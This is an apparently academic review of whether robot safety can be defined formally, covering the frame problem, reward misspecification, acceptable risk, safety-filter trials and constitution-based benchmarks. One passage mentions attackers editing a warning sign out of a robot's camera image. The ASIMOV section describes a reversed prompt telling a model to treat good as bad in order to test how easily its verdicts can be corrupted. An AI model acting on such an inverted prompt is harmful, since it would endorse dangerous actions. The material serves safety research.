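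Once its inputs are fixed, a mathematical rule has none of the debatable cases that Hart called the penumbra. At any measured distance, the robot either keeps the half-metre rule or breaks it. The debatable cases arise instead in the program that decides which part of the picture is the child. Fuller's objection still applies to the rule itself. Suppose the child holds out her empty plastic cup and the robot reaches slowly to take it. At 30 centimetres, the robot is clearly breaking the rule, but the parents wanted the rule to prevent scalds and collisions and would see no reason to apply it here.

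The best reply is that human law can't anticipate every case either, and it still works. Hart warned against exaggerating how unclear the law is, since a rule that is unclear in some cases can be clear in most. In the unclear cases, people can use judgment. If a rule bans sleeping in a railway station, a police officer can still let a passenger snore while waiting for a train, and a judge can correct the officer later.

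A robot could get similar help by asking a person, but answering takes time and attention. If a household robot makes 100 trips a day and 5 per cent of them raise a doubt, the household has to answer five questions a day, which may be bearable. A hospital with 50 such robots would have to answer 250. A self-driving car at 14 metres per second travels 140 metres while someone takes ten seconds to reply.

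Alternatively, the robot could judge for itself when the purpose of a rule doesn't apply. It could then take the cup, but the proof that it stays half a metre away would no longer hold. Its safety would depend on the program that judges purposes, for which nobody has a specification. An engineer can add an exception for empty cups and keep the proof, but only if they anticipate that case.

### The frame and qualification problems

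The next argument concerns the world model. The computer scientist McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with a puzzle about crossing a river in a boat. A program that solves the puzzle needs some common knowledge about boats, such as that people who get into a boat can get out on the other bank if the boat moves there. This rule fails if a rowing boat has a leak or no oars. Even if these exceptions are added, a critic can point out that a hawk might drop a cow turd into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. McCarthy calls the difficulty of listing every such exception the qualification problem.

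The frame problem is the related difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in 1969. If a robot lifts a pot, a logical description of the kitchen must also make clear that the fridge is still closed and the child is still on the floor. With 50 actions and 200 facts, writing out each unchanged fact for each action could take up to 10,000 statements. McCarthy thought a good solution to the qualification problem might solve this one too.

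Against proofs of safety, the argument is:

1. A proof needs statements such as "if the robot brakes fully, it stops within one metre".
2. Such a statement is true only if it excludes everything that could prevent the normal result.
3. Nobody can list everything that could, which for braking includes spilled oil, a marble under a wheel and the dog's lead.
4. So no such statement is strictly true of a real kitchen, and neither is any conclusion that depends on it.

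McCarthy's own solution was circumscription, a method of reasoning in which a program assumes that the things it knows about are all there are. A robot might know that wet floors and worn brakes prevent a normal stop. If it finds neither, it concludes that nothing prevents one. Unlike ordinary logic, circumscription allows new facts to overturn a conclusion, so the robot has to withdraw its own when it learns about the oil. McCarthy (1985) later judged that such reasoning had essentially solved the frame problem in the narrow sense, and proposed a separate name for the more general difficulty.

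Circumscription lets a robot act without an endless list of possible exceptions, as planning requires. It is less useful for a guarantee, because McCarthy stresses that its conclusions are "just conjectures". A robot's brakes can still fail after it has conjectured that nothing will stop them from working.

The philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus went further, arguing that people don't cope with unexpected situations by following rules at all. He thought they notice what matters through skill and experience, while a program that used rules to pick out the relevant facts would need more rules to apply those. McCarthy accepts that not all human reasoning is deduction, but denies that this is a reason to abandon logic. Modern robots that learn from examples are evidence that a machine can respond to a situation without a complete list of rules. This doesn't refute the argument about proofs,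 because nobody has written down what these robots respond to.

Engineers have a better reply for many physical dangers. They can measure or limit an effect without listing its causes, as in the braking calculation. A wheel sensor can detect reduced grip whether oil or water caused it. In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes safe design as also covering hazards that nobody can assign a meaningful probability. For example, a locking lid on the pot limits a spill whatever made the robot stumble, though the robot can't stir the soup while the lid is on.

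Another reply is to confine the robot to an operational design domain. If the domain is a dry, level floor in good light, the proof doesn't have to cover stairs, puddles or darkness. This is a sensible way to run a warehouse, but the cost rises quickly where conditions vary. Suppose the domain has 20 conditions, which hold independently of each other:

| Each condition holds | All 20 hold |
|---|---|
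| 99.9% of the time | 98% of the time |
| 99% of the time | 82% of the time |
| 95% of the time | 36% of the time |

A robot in a tidy warehouse might be in the first row and could work almost all day. In a home with small children, where a toy is often on the floor or a lamp is off, it might be in the last row and have to stop about two-thirds of the time. The designer can drop conditions to keep the robot working, but the proof then has to cover more situations. The robot also has to detect when it has left its domain, and the qualification problem applies to its sensors too.

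### The complexity of wishes

Even if a robot could predict the result of every action, its designer would still have to tell it which results to bring about. Yudkowsky (2007) examines this problem in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", you have a device that makes the outcomes you specify more likely. You are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your mother is trapped inside. You show the device her photograph and ask it to get her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. You could add a rule against explosions, but then she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. The device also has a Regret Button, and it makes any future in which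 someone presses it extremely unlikely. A burning beam kills you before you can reach the button.

The argument is:

1. A literal request can be met in many ways.
2. A sufficiently powerful machine may use any of them, including ones that would never occur to a person.
3. Each repair excludes only the ways that someone has thought of.
4. Almost anything people value can make a difference to whether a way is acceptable.
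5. So a request is safe only if it contains everything people value.

Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that a finite description of human values exists, but thinks it would be long. His argument is about how much information a machine's goals would have to contain, not how much the machine knows. In a 2024 note, he rejects the reading that AI could not understand or predict human values.

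The second premise depends on how strongly the device favours extreme results. If an outcome has an ordinary probability p and the device resets it with probability r, its new probability is proportional to p(1 − r). Suppose that, without the device, there is a 10 per cent chance that a firefighter carries your mother out, a 5 per cent chance that she jumps and is hurt, and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her out. If you ask only that she be outside, the device resets all three outcomes with the same probability, and the chances become about 67 per cent for the firefighter, 33 per cent for the jump and less than 0.001 per cent for the explosion. If the device favours distance so strongly that it gives the explosion a million times the weight of each of the others, the chance of an explosion rises to 87 per cent.

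A modest request therefore avoids the bizarre result, although she still gets hurt in an ordinary way one time in three. Similarly, a robot that settles for a normal delivery is less likely to do something outlandish than one that looks for the fastest delivery possible. But the household gives up unusually good solutions, and the robot will still have the accidents that are common in normal deliveries.

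Yudkowsky also makes an exception for machines that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". A slow robot with a weak arm and three permitted errands has few bad ways to fulfill a request, so a short list of prohibitions may be enough. But it can't lift a full stockpot or help someone who has fallen, and the household may have wanted a robot for such tasks.

### Inverse reward design

So far the machine has treated the written request as its final goal. It could instead treat the request as evidence of what its author wanted.

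This requires an assumption about how designers write rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy contains no further information about the environment in which the machine acts. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes instead that the designer had a particular environment in mind and wrote a reward that works well there. A robot that knows which environment this was can work out where the reward is reliable.

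In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so she never thinks about lava. Let φ count the features of a route, such as the number of grass cells, and let the weights w give the value of each feature, so that a route is worth w · φ. The probability that Alice writes the weights w̃, if her true weights are w, is

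P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes that w̃ produces in the environment she had in mind, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) · P(w)

Alice's environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward she writes. The true weight of lava has no effect on P(w̃ | w), so her reward is no evidence about that weight. A robot that takes her reward literally treats lava as permitted because the reward doesn't mention it. A robot using inverse reward design remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw her reward.

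Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each dirt cell costs 1. The direct route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and the detour crosses seven dirt cells. The robot considers three weights for lava equally likely:

| Route | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
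| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that maximises average reward drives through the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which is the detour.

They tested this on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also contained 5 per cent lava. They counted how often their robot and one that took the written reward literally entered lava cells. In the simpler tests, the robot had a feature that identified lava, although the designer had never thought about its weight. In one of these, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The literal robot could be drawn to such cells, while the new one headed for the target that both sensors identified.

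In the harder tests, no feature stood for lava. Each cell gave the robot a list of 50 numbers that depended on its terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava, because rewards that would have penalised lava were as likely as the one the designer wrote. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the robot received only the label.

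The method partly answers Yudkowsky, because nobody had to list lava as forbidden. It also resembles Fuller's way of reading a law, since the robot interprets the text in light of the situation its author had in mind. In the kitchen example, if the designer had tested the robot only around adults, the robot would have no evidence about crawling babies and would keep away from them.

The robot would also avoid anything else that is new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the lava in the table were a pot of gold, the robot would do the same calculation and take the same detour. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to making the method useful. A warehouse may have few new objects in a month, but a home can have several after one birthday party, and the robot would have to avoid each one or ask about it.

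The inference works only if the true reward is close to one that the robot considers possible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes a reward of this form, based on features fixed beforehand. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would represent the true reward well. The robot also has to solve planning problems to interpret the reward, which becomes hard in complex environments. Finally, the model of Alice's mistakes is simple and doesn't account for a designer who errs in the same direction every time, such as one who always underestimates how fast toddlers move.

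### Acceptable risk

Even a robot that knew exactly what its designer wanted might be wrong to do it, because other people share the kitchen. This leads to an argument about value:

1. Every useful robot exposes somebody to some risk.
2. A specification has to permit some of these risks and forbid others.
3. Mathematics can show how large a risk is, but not whether it is acceptable or who should bear it.
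4. So a specification of safety contains a value judgement that mathematics cannot supply.

Much of Hansson's work supports the third premise. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he notes that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These numbers reflect what people accept, which does not show that the risks are acceptable.

Hansson uses the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory to show why the size of a risk is not enough to decide whether to take it. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will die with a probability of 0.9, or release the gas, which exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so a manager who follows a rule of minimising expected deaths would send him in. Hansson argues that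 a rational person may refuse to do so, because sending him could be unfair and violate his rights.

The same conflict can arise in a kitchen without anyone noticing. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. The first passes the grandmother's chair, with a one-in-a-million risk of scalding her on each trip. The second passes four members of the family, with a risk of 0.3 in a million for each of them. Over 3,650 trips a year, the grandmother's risk on the first route is 0.37 per cent. On the second, each person's risk is 0.11 per cent and the total is 0.44 per cent. A robot that minimises expected scalds will always take the first route because its total risk is lower, even though the grandmother bears all of it.

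Familiar moral principles don't provide a formula either. An absolute right not to be exposed to risk would forbid driving through a town where other people live. If everyone exposed had to consent, any one of them could stop another person from driving or burning coal. Hansson finds nothing in theories of rights that determines a probability below which the right would lapse. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), he proposes a weaker right, which others may normally override only when the exposure is in the person's own interest. He also rejects the idea that experts should make such decisions, since their role is to investigate the facts and options.

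A defender of mathematical safety can accept all this. Once people have decided how to share a risk, a designer can usually write the decision down. For example, a robot could minimise the total risk subject to a limit for each person:

minimise Σ p_i subject to p_i ≤ p_max for every person i

where p_i is the risk to person i. In the gas leak, a limit of 0.01 rules out sending the repairman, and the manager has to release the gas. In the kitchen, a yearly limit of 0.2 per cent rules out the route past the grandmother. The value argument therefore doesn't show that safety has no mathematical definition. It shows that a definition can be exact, and a robot can provably meet it, while people still have good reason to reject it.

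Someone also has to choose p_max, and one number will not suit every home. A limit strict enough for a family with a toddler would make the robot needlessly slow for two healthy adults. If each household chose its own limit, the adults could accept a higher risk in exchange for faster service, which seems fair as long as they are the only people exposed. Hansson thinks there is a big difference between risking your own life for your own gain and risking someone else's. If a neighbour visits with her two-year-old, they are exposed to the risk the hosts accepted, and the positions and speeds in the robot's state don't show who agreed to it.

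## Trials of formal safety limits on robots

Proofs that a robot will stay within a safety limit assume accurate maps and motors that follow commands. Real robots only approximate both, so researchers have tested safety filters on hardware. They began with obstacles, where the limit is a distance, and more recently turned to spills, wet floors and other hazards that are hard to express as distances.

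### Poisson filters on a quadruped and a humanoid

Bahati and colleagues tested their Poisson safety functions on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in an area of 3 by 3 metres. The controller steered the robot straight towards a goal and ignored obstacles, while the filter adjusted its velocity commands. From each of three starting points, the robot walked round the obstacles, and the safety function h stayed above zero throughout. In a further test, the robot followed a wave-shaped path while the researchers moved a desk chair and a box around, and h again stayed positive.

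The researchers told a Unitree G1 humanoid with the same filter to hold its position and introduced a moving obstacle. The robot lagged behind its commands and briefly left the safe set, but did not hit anything. The quadruped did better because it followed its velocity commands with very little error.

The absence of collisions is better evidence of safety than the sign of h. The program computes h from the same map that the filter uses, so h would stay positive even if the map left out an obstacle. The robots also had better information than they would have in a home, since a fixed camera filmed the whole area and a motion-capture system supplied each robot's position. A household robot must estimate its position and often cannot see behind furniture.

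### SHIELD on a humanoid

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, dealt with this kind of lag by measuring it. They used the same model of humanoid, which is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 40 kilograms. It walked with either the manufacturer's controller or one they had trained by trial and error in simulation. For each controller, they recorded about six minutes of walking without obstacles. They then trained a neural network to predict the range of possible differences between the robot's actual motion and the commanded motion.

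The average predicted error corrects the command. If the robot tends to walk 0.1 metres per second too slowly, the program asks for 0.6 when it wants 0.5. The spread of the errors adds a margin to the barrier condition, which Yang and colleagues write for separate time steps:

E[h(x_(k+1))] ≥ αh(x_k)

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the robot more cautious. With α = 0.9, the expected value of h may fall by at most a tenth in one step. The designer chooses an acceptable probability of leaving the safe set within K steps, and a program calculates α from it.

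In the indoor tests, a planner drew a path past one or more fixed obstacles, which the robot detected with its own laser scanner. A run succeeded if the robot passed the obstacles without touching them. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of following the path:

- With no filter, the robot strayed from the path and did not completely avoid the obstacle.
- With a standard barrier filter, which ignores the learned errors, it either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to arrive.
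- With the full method, it got past without contact.

In the outdoor tests, a person with a joystick either steered the robot straight at pedestrians or left it standing as they approached, and the filter kept the robot away from them. The paper does not give the number of runs for any of the hardware tests, so the tests show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

The simulations consisted of 100 trials of 2,000 steps each. The share of steps with h below zero, meaning that the robot was outside the safe set, stayed well under the probability that the designer had chosen. However, the theorem limits a different quantity, the probability that the robot leaves the safe set at least once in K steps. If the robot had left the safe set for a single step in every trial, the reported share would have been only 0.05 per cent.

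The guarantee also weakens with time, because the program starts a new calculation after every K steps and the risks add up. If the designer allows a risk of 1 per cent per period, and each period lasts 1.2 seconds, about as often as the humanoid updated its error estimate, the bound on the total risk reaches 100 per cent after two minutes and no longer rules anything out. The true risk may be far lower. The proof also covers only one obstacle, and the spread of errors comes from six minutes of recorded walks on one floor, which provide little evidence about how the robot walks on a wet floor.

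### Learning from images what failure looks like

An engineer can write the distance to a chair as a formula, but nobody has a comparable formula for spilling soup. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used labelled images instead:

1. The robot records camera images and its own actions, including some that end badly.
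2. One neural network compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. Another learns to predict how z changes after each action. Together they form a learned world model.
3. People label the images that show a failure. A classifier ℓ learns to give positive scores to the latent states of safe images and negative scores to those of failures.
4. A learning program tries out actions inside the world model to compute a safety value V:

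V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

where a is an action and z′ the latent state that follows it. This closely resembles the reachability calculation for the kitchen robot, but a learned score replaces the distance, and an average over the model's predictions replaces the opponent who always picks the worst disturbance. A state with a positive ℓ and a negative V is one where nothing has gone wrong yet, but the model predicts that no action can prevent it. If the proposed action leads to a state with V above a small threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a separate safety policy chooses the action.

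Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, a simulated car that must steer round a disc at constant speed. They used 250 starting states from which an exact solution avoids the disc. The filter, working from images, kept the car off the disc in 240 of these cases, and a similar filter given the car's true position did so in 246.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The policy behind all four results had already received a penalty in training for knocking them over. Two of the filters used a limit on the estimated risk, in the manner of a constrained decision process. Each row covers 50 runs:

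| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With the stricter risk limit, the robot was nearly useless and still knocked over a block in 11 runs. With the latent filter, it was more useful and knocked over blocks less often, although a block still fell in one run in five.

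The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles, and a run failed if any fell out. For the world model, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 sequences of random motion, plus 150 in which the robot picked up the bag without spilling and 150 in which it spilled. The filter blocked the movement when a remote operator pulled the bag up sharply by its closed end. It slowed a sideways swing and did not interfere when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

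They also trained a deliberately poor policy from demonstrations in which the bag was lifted by its closed end with the opening sealed. In 15 runs with the filter and 15 without, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent, which fits a drop from 11 to 4. Without the filter, the policy often spilled about 85 per cent of the bag's contents. With it, all but one of the remaining spills involved less than 5 per cent. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not cause extra spills.

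### What the labels leave out

This method uses labels instead of a written definition. The specification is the classifier's boundary between positive and negative scores, so nobody had to describe a spill in terms of positions and speeds. This suits harms that people recognise on sight, but not harms that a camera cannot detect, since soup with peanuts in it can look the same as soup without. Someone must still settle debatable cases, such as a sweet balanced on the lip of the bag, and those decisions become hard to inspect once they are encoded in the weights of a neural network. A learned specification therefore loses some of the transparency that defenders of formal methods value.

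The guarantee also becomes narrower. According to Nakamura and colleagues, even a perfect solution for V would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. To test the effect of missing data, they removed all right turns from the car's training data. The filter then classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the disc only by turning right.

That gap made the filter too cautious, but gaps can also make filters too permissive. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that latent filters can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe. Their filter, which they tested in simulation and on a Franka arm, also steers the robot away from states where the world model's predictions are too uncertain. Like the robot that avoided both lava and gold, a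 robot with this filter may avoid harmless things because they are new.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that adjusts while the robot is running. The filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one inferred from the next camera image. It uses recent errors to build a set of plausible deviations, then acts on the lowest safety value in that set. The paper reports fewer failures in simulation and on hardware, even with incorrect world models. But the set grows only after an error has occurred, so the filter offers little protection if the first large error causes an accident.

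### Constraints inferred from the scene

A wet-floor sign is a small obstacle, and a robot with a distance filter will steer round it and straight onto the wet floor. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, have a robot work out such rules from what its camera shows. They give it only a general instruction to behave safely. The rest happens in three stages:

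1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, names the objects that matter for safety and attaches one of four spatial terms to each: on, near, around or between. For the sign, the output is "around (wet floor sign)", marked as unsafe.
2. A segmentation program finds the sign in the image and enlarges its outline. Depth measurements place the result on a grid of the floor. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the measurements that fall in it are safe.
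3. The program sets h to the distance from the edge of the unsafe area, and a barrier function enforces it. With the value of α in the experiments, a robot one metre from the edge may approach it at up to 0.25 metres per second.

"Between" covers arrangements such as a line of traffic cones, which closes off an area even though a robot could drive through the gaps.

Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials per method in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential street. In half, the planner's route led somewhere the robot should not go, such as past cones. In the other half, the route was acceptable and the filter was supposed to leave it unchanged.

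| Where the rules came from | Acceptable routes completed | Unacceptable routes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers, who knew the correct rules | 100% | 96.6% |
| The vision-language model, from camera images | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| A language model, before the robot entered the building | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The third row supports the critics, because general rules written in advance prevented only 5 of the 30 unacceptable routes. But people who knew the place could write rules that worked almost every time, as the first row shows, which supports the critics' opponents. The rows differ in whether the rule writers knew the building. An engineer can often get that knowledge for a warehouse, but rarely for every home where a robot will be sold.

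The method completed 13 of 15 acceptable routes and prevented 13 of 15 unacceptable ones on a real four-legged robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, in a laboratory with desks, people and hazard signs. Obstacle avoidance alone again completed every acceptable route but prevented none of the unacceptable ones. One of the method's four failures came from a rule that was too strict, and the other three came from rules that the program attached to the wrong place or object.

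Ravichandran and colleagues attributed none of the failures, in simulation or on the robot, to the barrier function, the part of the system with the classical proof. The errors lay in the rule or the map that the barrier function received. In two of the simulated failures, the vision-language model identified the danger too late. It took about 4 seconds to process an image, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels two metres in that time.

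They also prove a probabilistic guarantee, under which the robot stays out of unsafe areas on at least 90 per cent of its trips. If a household robot made ten trips a day, this would still allow an average of one unsafe trip a day. The figure also depends on several assumptions:

- The robot starts with at least 4 metres of safe space around it.
- An update to the map never suddenly marks the robot's current position as unsafe.
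- The model detects dangers about as reliably in new places as it did in 100 test images from the experimental settings.

The last assumption matters most. The test images came from the same kinds of scene as the trials, and the score measured whether the model proposed the right rule. It did not measure whether the program then put the rule in the right place, and misplaced rules caused most of the failures on the real robot.

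### A verified module inside a learned policy

A robot that follows spoken instructions may use a neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters, far too many for existing verification programs. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides the policy in two so that only a small part needs verification. A large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, and passes a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives measurements from safety sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner, and alone chooses the action.

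Each property states that the small network never chooses certain actions when the sensor readings are in a given range:

| Robot | Sensor readings | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated disc in a square arena | Within a tenth of the arena's width from the right-hand edge | Move right |
| Indoor robot on wheels | Three middle distances of at most 0.2 m | Forward |
| Indoor robot on wheels | Three leftmost distances of at most 0.2 m | Left turn, forward |
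| Simulated outdoor quadruped | Within 2 m of a boundary and facing it | Forward |

A property has to hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, so it still holds if the model mistakes a child for a cushion. This makes it stronger than the 90 per cent guarantee for inferred constraints, which depends on how often a large model is right.

The verification program searches for regions of the input space where the small network satisfies all the properties. It certified 99.4 per cent of the inputs for the simulated disc, 78.9 and 91.2 per cent for two versions of the indoor robot, and 82.7 per cent for the quadruped. The certificates are statistical, giving 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified inputs violate a property. For inputs outside the certified region, a shield checks each action while the robot is running and replaces any that would violate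 a property.

In simulation, policies without the shield violated the limits in up to 2.7 per cent of episodes, and policies with the shield never violated them. The shield lowered the success rate of one version of the indoor robot from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent.

Corsi and colleagues also tested a Stretch, a wheeled household robot, in a room of 2.5 by 1.8 metres with three marked goals. With the shield, the robot reached the right goal in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1 per cent) and never collided. Without the shield, it reached the goal equally often but collided in 5 of 18 episodes (27.8 per cent).

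The properties do not rule out every collision. Read literally, the rule about the middle distances applies only when all three are at most 20 centimetres. The scanner readings are 18 degrees apart, or about 6 centimetres at that range, so a chair leg 3 centimetres wide can affect only one of them. A robot that drove into the chair leg would still satisfy the rule. The laser scanner also measures at only one height. If it gets no valid reading in some direction, which can happen with reflective surfaces, the program records the maximum distance of 3 metres, so a glass door could count as open space.

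An engineer can fix these problems by writing better properties or adding sensors. It is harder to extend the method to dangers that depend on what the objects are. Corsi and colleagues exclude dangers that a robot has to recognise from a full image, and their example is a glass cup near the edge of a table. The pot on the edge of the counter is the same kind of danger. To cover it, the small network would need an input that represents "edge" and "pot", and the proof would then depend on the large network that supplies that input.

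### How much a few dozen runs can establish

The hardware trials are small, so their failure rates are uncertain. The last column of this table gives the range of true failure rates that are reasonably compatible with each result, at the usual 95 per cent level:

| Trial | Failures | Compatible failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson filter on the quadruped | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
| Latent filter with the bag of sweets | 4 of 15 | 8–55% |
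| Inferred constraints, unacceptable routes | 2 of 15 | 2–40% |
| Verified module with shield | 0 of 18 | 0–19% |

Even these ranges are valid only if the runs are independent, but the 15 unacceptable routes came from three tasks, each repeated five times. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot collides on fewer than one trip in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 trips without a collision, and the result would apply only to places like the test sites.

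Comparisons require fewer runs. If the shield on the Stretch had made no difference, the chance of all five collisions falling in the episodes without it would have been only about 2 per cent. So it is reasonable to conclude that the shield enforced its limit in that room. The results with the bag of sweets support a similar conclusion about the latent filter, and the trials with Spot clearly show that obstacle avoidance alone does not keep a robot behind a line of cones.

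More runs of the same kind would narrow the ranges but would not test whether the limit was the right one. In these trials, the researchers who built each system also chose the hazards and decided what counted as a failure. A robot that carefully set down a pot with its handle over the edge of the counter would pass a test that counts only collisions and spills. Researchers could test the limit by showing recordings of the robot to people who had no part in writing the limit and counting how often they call a scene dangerous while h is positive. Parents of small children would probably object to the pot handle, but they could do so only if the test included a counter.

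## Tests of safety rules written in ordinary language

Sinha and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every semantic constraint such parents would want, and a rough count supports their doubt. A kitchen with 200 kinds of object contains 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Most are harmless, but somebody would have to identify the harmful ones.

Limits on distance and speed can miss hazards that depend on context or appear after a delay, the two axes of the paper's spectrum. Turning off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance and dangerous at other times, even though the robot moves in the same way. A blanket left on a space heater may start a fire after the robot has left the room, so a filter that checks only the next two seconds doesn't detect the danger.

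These contextual hazards are one of three groups in the taxonomy. The second is misalignment, in which a robot violates people's values, for example by making a rude gesture or sweeping rubbish under a rug, even though its user means no harm. The third is adversarial actors, who misuse or attack a robot, perhaps by editing a warning sign out of its camera image.

Writing a rule in ordinary language saves listing every dangerous combination, because a general word covers many at once. "Never put anything flammable on anything hot" covers a blanket on a heater, a tea towel on a stove and thousands of other pairs. But applying the rule requires identifying what is flammable and what is hot, which machines could not do until recently.

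### Generating rules from pictures and injury reports

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, give the rules to a vision-language model. They call a set of such rules a constitution, and use it by placing the text at the start of the model's prompt. They generated many of the rules automatically:

1. They took ordinary pictures from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
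2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the new picture.
3. Gemini invented several contexts for the picture and wrote desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
4. It also wrote a rule to prevent the undesirable ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

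The context matters because cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but not for a butler. A merging program then kept each rule only if it added something new and did not conflict with those already chosen.

The instructions became part of a benchmark called ASIMOV, which tests whether a model's judgments match people's. Other questions, such as one about slicing carrots on a mandoline without the guard, came from American hospital reports. Sermanet and colleagues also photographed scenes for questions that can be answered only by looking at the picture. For example, whether "Place finger under this" is safe depends on the object shown. Another set contains dilemmas, many from science fiction.

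People voted on whether instructions were desirable, which is a broader question than whether following them would injure someone. The validation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. A model's score is the share of its verdicts that match the labels, so random guessing scores about 50 per cent.

### Amending the First Law

A generated rule can still give the wrong answer, as can a well-known one such as Asimov's First Law. Sermanet and colleagues imagine a robot surgeon that follows this law strictly and refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting the patient counts as injuring a human being.

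Researchers repair such rules with a language model. The model generates a scene in which the rule gives a bad result, writes an amendment to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more such scenes. For Asimov's First Law, the amendment requires the robot to minimise harm, which permits surgery.

The amended law can fail in new ways. Suppose a patient will die without a kidney and a healthy visitor has two. Taking one from the visitor by force might minimise total harm, although the original law clearly forbade it. A further amendment could require consent, but then the robot could not operate on someone who arrives unconscious after a crash. An exception for emergencies would allow that operation, but it could also allow surgery on an unconscious patient who carries a card refusing it.

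The loop ends when the language model fails to generate another counterexample, though others may exist. The amendments can also make a rule worse in other situations. Asimov's three laws agreed with the human labels 85.1 per cent of the time as he wrote them, and 81.5 per cent after ten rounds of amendment.

### Scores with and without rules

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro, running each test in two conditions. In the normal condition, the model judged each instruction by the constitution's rules. In the reversed condition, they also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the verdicts depend on the constitution's text and how much on the model's own moral judgments.

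| Rules | Length in characters | Normal | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two scores in the last row. Without rules, the average is 58.6 per cent. Nearly all of this difference comes from the reversed condition. The comparison there is somewhat unfair because the model without rules had to classify instructions by whether they were undesirable, which the reversed prompt affects directly, while the others had to classify them by whether they violated a text.

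In the normal condition, the longest set in the table beat no rules by about 4 points, and the unamended set of 32 did worse than no rules. With 1,140 labels, chance alone could move a score by about 2 points either way. The best of 339 constitutions will also tend to look better than it is, because some will score well on these questions by chance. So the evidence that rules improve a well-behaved model's judgement is weak, and much weaker than the evidence that detailed rules make its verdicts harder to corrupt.

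The scores also count every mistake equally. Suppose half of 100 instructions are harmful, and two models each get 88 right. One blocks 12 harmless instructions, while the other allows 12 harmful ones. A household would find the first model annoying and the second dangerous. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues want robot safety tests to grade failures by severity.

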